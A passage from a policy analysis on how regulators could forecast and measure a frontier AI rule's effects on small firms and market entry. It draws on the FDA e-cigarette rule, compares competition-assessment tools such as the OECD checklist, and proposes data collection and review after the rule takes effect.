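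The FCC has two advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Under a separate statute, it must give small businesses a chance to take part in auctions, and the number of licences limits the number of winners. Nothing similar limits the number of future AI labs. Still, an analyst could build a reasonable list of potential entrants from companies that have trained models with 10^24 to 10^25 operations, reserved large amounts of computing power or raised money to train a model. The agency could then report the rule's cost if none, five or 20 of them crossed the threshold within five years.

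### When FDA forecast that firms would leave

An agency can forecast how a rule will affect exit and entry. In May 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes, so companies needed its approval to sell most of them. FDA's *Deeming Tobacco Products to be Subject to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2016) included a full regulatory flexibility analysis instead of a certification. According to a later court opinion on FindLaw, FDA concluded that the rule would have a significant effect on a substantial number of small entities and that premarket review "could lead to significant product exit and reduced entry".

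The think tank American Action Forum thought the danger was severe. Its *Final FDA E-Cigarettes Rule* (2016) put the total cost at $1.1 billion and the paperwork at 1.6 million hours a year, more than two and a half times the estimate for the proposed version. It calculated that the cost per company exceeded the average payroll of establishments in all four size classes it examined, including about $1.2 million for those with 20 to 49 employees. It also cited earlier estimates that the rule endangered 99% of the e-cigarette market. The think tank is generally sceptical of regulation, but FDA's own finding was consistent with this view.

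The rule covered more small firms than its name suggests. Shops that mixed their own e-liquid counted as manufacturers, according to Truth Initiative's *Final deeming regulation at a glance*. A frontier AI rule could likewise cover startups if it treated everyone who fine-tunes a large model as its developer.

The rule also favoured cigarettes over e-cigarettes, because the underlying statute exempted tobacco products that were on the market on 15 February 2007, which included many cigarettes but almost no e-cigarettes. This was a barrier to entry even in Stigler's narrow sense, because new products had to bear a cost that old ones did not. Changing the date was the most obvious remedy for the effects that FDA forecast, but the agency concluded that it had no power to do so.

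FDA repeatedly postponed the application deadline until a court set one for September 2020. By then, companies had applied to sell more than six million products, and FDA rejected the great majority. It authorised the first e-cigarette, from R.J. Reynolds, in October 2021. By July 2025 it had authorised 39 products from four companies, three of them part of large tobacco groups. The forecast of exit was therefore broadly right about the legal market.

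It was much less accurate about what people would buy. Thousands of unauthorised products stayed on sale, many of them disposable devices from China, because FDA struggled to enforce the rule. Companies that complied lost sales to those products. If customers could download unapproved foreign models, an approval rule for AI models could have the same problem, and the American newcomers that complied would suffer most.

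FDA later wrote a separate analysis for a proposed rule on the content of applications, and its table of contents lists a section on the treatment of market consolidation from the 2016 rule. An analyst of any second rule has to choose the baseline carefully. If the first rule has already driven out most small firms and the analyst measures from the market that remains, the second rule will seem to harm hardly anyone.

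An agency that expects firms to exit does not always do a full analysis. Mulligan reports that the Agriculture Department estimated that about 150 small shops might leave a food-aid programme because of new stocking rules, but still certified that the rule would not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities. For a frontier AI rule, the agency should treat a predicted exit as significant unless it can show that the firm would have left without the rule.

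### Tools designed to find harm to competition

Other governments and organisations have tests that could supplement the RFA. Applied to the invented rule, they produce quite different results.

| Tool | What it asks | Result for the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| OECD competition checklist | Does the rule limit the number of suppliers, their ability or incentive to compete, or customers' choices? | A fuller study, because the rule may raise the cost of entry |
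| EU SME test | Which small and medium-sized firms does the proposal affect, what will it cost them, and what could reduce the cost? | Lighter duties for A and B |
| UK small and micro business assessment | Can the government exempt firms with fewer than 50 staff? | An exemption for A by default, but not for B |
| US order of April 2025 | Which existing rules create unnecessary barriers to entry? | Nothing until the rule is in force |

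The OECD checklist comes closest to addressing entrenchment. It calls for a fuller study of the market if a rule creates a licence, significantly raises the cost of entry or raises some suppliers' costs more than others'. An analyst would then consider whether rivals could still challenge D, instead of stopping after finding that D was not small. But the checklist sets no numerical threshold for a significant increase in the cost of entry, so an official who wants the rule can say that the increase is not significant.

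The European Commission's SME test resembles the RFA more closely. Officials identify the affected firms, consult them, measure the costs and look for ways to reduce them. A has few staff and no turnover, so it would count as a small or medium-sized firm unless a large company controlled it. Officials using the test would easily find B's burden, but the test includes no special method for predicting how the market would change.

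The British assessment requires the government to justify applying a new rule to small firms. That would help many newcomers, but it would also perversely exempt A by default, because A has only 40 staff despite its $2 billion, while B would pay because it has 120. In 2022 the government extended the idea to firms with up to 499 staff, so B would be considered for exemption too. The government could refuse either exemption by showing that it would defeat the rule's purpose.

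President Trump's order of 9 April 2025, *Reducing Anti-Competitive Regulatory Barriers*, required agencies to list existing regulations that create monopolies, unnecessary barriers to entry or licensing requirements that unduly limit competition. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department were then to recommend which ones to repeal or change. The order addresses competition much more directly than the RFA does, but it called for a one-time search and gives no way to measure a barrier.

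The OECD checklist would add the most to an RFA analysis. An analyst could use it to identify the ways the rule might affect competition, then estimate the size of each effect with the measures above. The agency could do this voluntarily under the current Act.

### Checking the forecast after the rule takes effect

The agency should start collecting data before it publishes a proposal, because developers may react to a rule long before they have to obey it, as Janßen and colleagues found with Europe's privacy law. Two years of earlier data would help, covering:

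- new labs that intend to train large models, and labs that close or sell themselves
- the number and size of investments in them
- training runs between 10^24 and 10^26 operations
- the time between the end of training and release
- spending on audits, lawyers and safety staff

Training runs are the hardest item to measure because developers seldom publish how much compute they use. The agency could ask them confidentially, but a compulsory survey of companies below the threshold would burden the small firms the agency is trying to protect. A short voluntary survey would burden them less, but companies that had given up on entering the market would be the least likely to answer.

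The comparison group should face the same investors and chip prices but not the rule. One option is startups that build AI products with much smaller models. Suppose that large-model labs receive 20 investments in the year before the rule and 16 in the year after, while investments in the comparison group fall from 50 to 45. Without the rule, investments in the labs might also have fallen 10%, to 18, so the estimated effect of the rule is a loss of two investments rather than the full drop of four.

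Two is too few to be convincing, since chance could easily move a yearly count of 18 up or down by four. The comparison could also exaggerate the effect. If the rule led investors to move money from large-model labs to the other startups, each diverted investment would lower one count and raise the other.

The audit subsidy offers a better comparison. If more small developers apply than the budget can cover, the agency could choose among them by lottery and see whether the winners release more models or survive longer than the losers. A lottery would avoid most of the problems of comparing different kinds of company, but it would measure the effect of the subsidy, not of the whole rule, and would take several years to include enough developers.

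A cluster of training runs just below 10^25 operations would suggest that developers were avoiding the rule. But better algorithms also lead developers to train smaller models, so the analyst should look for a similar cluster just below a number with no legal meaning, such as 5 × 10^24. Interviews could then show whether developers had dropped projects or only scaled them down.

The Act's ten-year deadline for reviewing a rule is far too late for this industry. A first review after two years could check whether compliance really costs $2 million and whether small developers can find an auditor, since neither question requires a large sample. The agency should publish its forecasts and chosen measures before the rule takes effect, so that neither its staff nor the rule's critics can pick the measures after seeing the results.
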